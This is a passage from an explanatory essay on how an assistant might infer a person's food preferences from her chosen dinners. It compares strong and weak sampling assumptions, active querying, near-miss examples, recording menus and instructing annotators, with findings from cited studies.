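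This approach needs a lot of data. The gesture result used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In another test, where the arm circled the wrong place, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered the score on the same kind of task from 78% to 2%. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the method approaches the best possible performance as data accumulate. But even the best possible inference from three ambiguous dinners is an average over the people who might have shown them. If 63% of those people like risotto, no amount of training data will reveal whether the woman is one of them.

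The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. An assistant trained in a city with every kind of restaurant would be overconfident on a street with only one takeaway. A person's behaviour can also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning a person's mistakes assume the person's policy stays fixed. A woman who starts choosing dinners to teach the assistant would break that assumption.

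People may be able to adjust to an individual more quickly. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, a study from December 2025, participants watched a figure take four toys of the rarer kind from a box of 7 rare and 31 common ones. Normally this suggests that the figure prefers the rare kind, but in one condition it then moved towards a common toy. Overall, the study found that a small amount of such counterevidence can lead children and adults to suspend principles they usually rely on. An assistant could similarly check whether the dishes a woman shows it match the ones she chooses from a full menu.

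### Letting the assistant pick the dishes

A designer can also control how the examples are chosen, so the learner doesn't have to infer it. If the assistant picks every dish and the woman labels each one, the weak sampling assumption is correct by construction.

Testing dishes on her takes up her time, and how much depends heavily on how the assistant picks them. Suppose she wants only vegetarian Indian food. To rule out "vegetarian", the assistant has to offer her one of the 30 vegetarian dishes that aren't Indian. If it picks dishes at random from the full list, it needs nine to have a 95% chance of including one. If it picks at random from the lopsided pool, where only one dish in 30 qualifies, it needs 89. If it chooses the risotto on purpose, it needs only that dish. But choosing on purpose only tests boundaries the assistant has thought of. If her real rule is "nothing with mushrooms",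 her refusal of the risotto will mislead it, whereas a wide range of random dishes might eventually expose the mistake.

### Asking for near misses

The woman could instead give examples of what she doesn't want, especially dishes that almost qualify. Like the refusals in the earlier examples, these can rule out broader hypotheses whether the assistant assumes strong or weak sampling.

People seem to give near misses without much prompting. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 people to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". Participants could give any number of positive and negative examples, and they gave nearly equal numbers of each. The negative examples were often slightly altered positive ones, such as 1234 after 12345. Participants also tended to group related examples and start with a positive one.

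Ouyang and Frank then compared two programs on these examples, one that assumed weak sampling and one that assumed a helpful teacher. The second was generally more accurate. In one case it gave the right rule a probability of 0.8, while the first gave it 0.25. However, the programs chose between only three rules, and the researchers had collected examples of people teaching all three. The task would be much harder with an open-ended list of tastes.

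The participants also labelled 6.6% of their examples wrongly. At that error rate, a weak-sampling assistant that heard the woman reject risotto would be 78% sure of "vegetarian Indian" instead of certain. Ouyang and Frank suggest that errors might be particularly damaging for learners that expect careful teaching. Such an assistant would treat a mistaken example as one the woman had chosen for a reason.

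### Recording what else was available

If the assistant saves the menu with each order, it doesn't have to guess what the options were. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer preferences from people's travel, explains that choices reveal what people value only relative to the opportunities and information they had. If a model omits something relevant, the reward it learns can treat constraints or selection effects as preferences.

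A record of the pool also makes the choice between strong and weak sampling less important. The earlier calculation with the lopsided pool assumed that a woman who picked her own dinners could choose from all 100 dishes. Suppose instead that she could choose only from the lopsided pool, just as the infants' experimenter could take only balls that were in the box. The risotto's chance is then 76% under strong sampling and 80% under weak sampling. The assistant still can't tell which is true (it gives strong sampling a 53% probability), but the two estimates differ by only four percentage points.

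Saving menus takes storage and may reveal where she has been. A saved menu also doesn't show which dishes she noticed. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts, but a record of the available options would have included both packs. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for choices that seem unrealistic given its assumed set of options and then check that set with the person, but they didn't test this.

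### Telling people how the assistant will read their examples

The designer could also choose an assumption and ask people to behave accordingly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with comparisons in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, watched pairs of routes and said which they preferred. The researchers tried to get them to judge each route either by the points earned on the part shown or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones.

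Showing people the relevant score beside each route moved their answers towards the intended rule. Showing scores isn't practical when the learner doesn't know what people value, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried training people to use one of the rules. With ten people in each group, the training worked for both rules in the same game. In a different game, only the training in counting points had a reliable effect. People trained to judge decisions reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculations tired them.

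Changing the question was easier but less effective. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small, reliable shift towards counting points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no reliable shift towards judging decisions. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the only reliable effect of a question meant to encourage a third way of judging was to move people towards judging decisions. These groups had nine or ten people each. The learner didn't always benefit when people followed the intended rule more closely. The rewards it inferred from the answers of people trained to count points led to comparatively poor behaviour.

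In all these experiments, the researchers picked the routes, so the results don't show whether people would follow an instruction such as "choose three dishes at random from everything you like". That may be hard if favourites come to mind first. The instruction could also change what a person is trying to achieve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators changed their judgements because they believed their answers would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own views to teach it a norm. Someone who knows how the assistant reads her examples might likewise start teaching it instead of showing it a fair sample.

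### Asking when the two assumptions disagree

An assistant could keep both assumptions and ask a question only when they would lead it to act differently. After the three dinners, it could order another vegetarian Indian dish under either assumption without asking. But the assumptions lead to very different conclusions about the risotto, so the assistant should ask before ordering it or ruling it out.

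Joint inference can help the assistant decide whether an answer is worth the interruption. Suppose an unwanted dish and a missed dish are equally bad. With the lopsided pool, the assistant's best guess about the risotto has a 37% chance of being wrong, so it should ask if the interruption does less than 37% as much harm as a mistake. With the even pool, the chance is only 3%. But an assistant that wrongly assumed the even pool would rarely ask, and would keep leaving the risotto out. Asking whenever strong and weak sampling disagree prevents that error, but leads to more questions when the even pool is correct.

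The assistant also has to decide what to ask. Asking "Did you choose these from everything you like?" could help with many dishes at once, but she may not know what she overlooked. "Would you like mushroom risotto?" is easier to answer. With the lopsided pool, there is a 37% chance she will say no, which would also rule out lamb. If she says yes, there is a 62% chance that she likes lamb, so the assistant will need to ask about that too.
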